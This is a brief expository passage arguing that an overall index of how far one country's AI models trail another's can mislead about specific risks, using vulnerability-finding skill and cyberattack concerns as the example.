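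A lag on a general index may be a poor guide to a specific danger. One country's models could be eight months behind another's overall but only two months behind in finding software flaws, if the trailing country's companies concentrate on that skill. Officials worried about cyberattacks would learn more from comparing the two countries' models directly on that skill.
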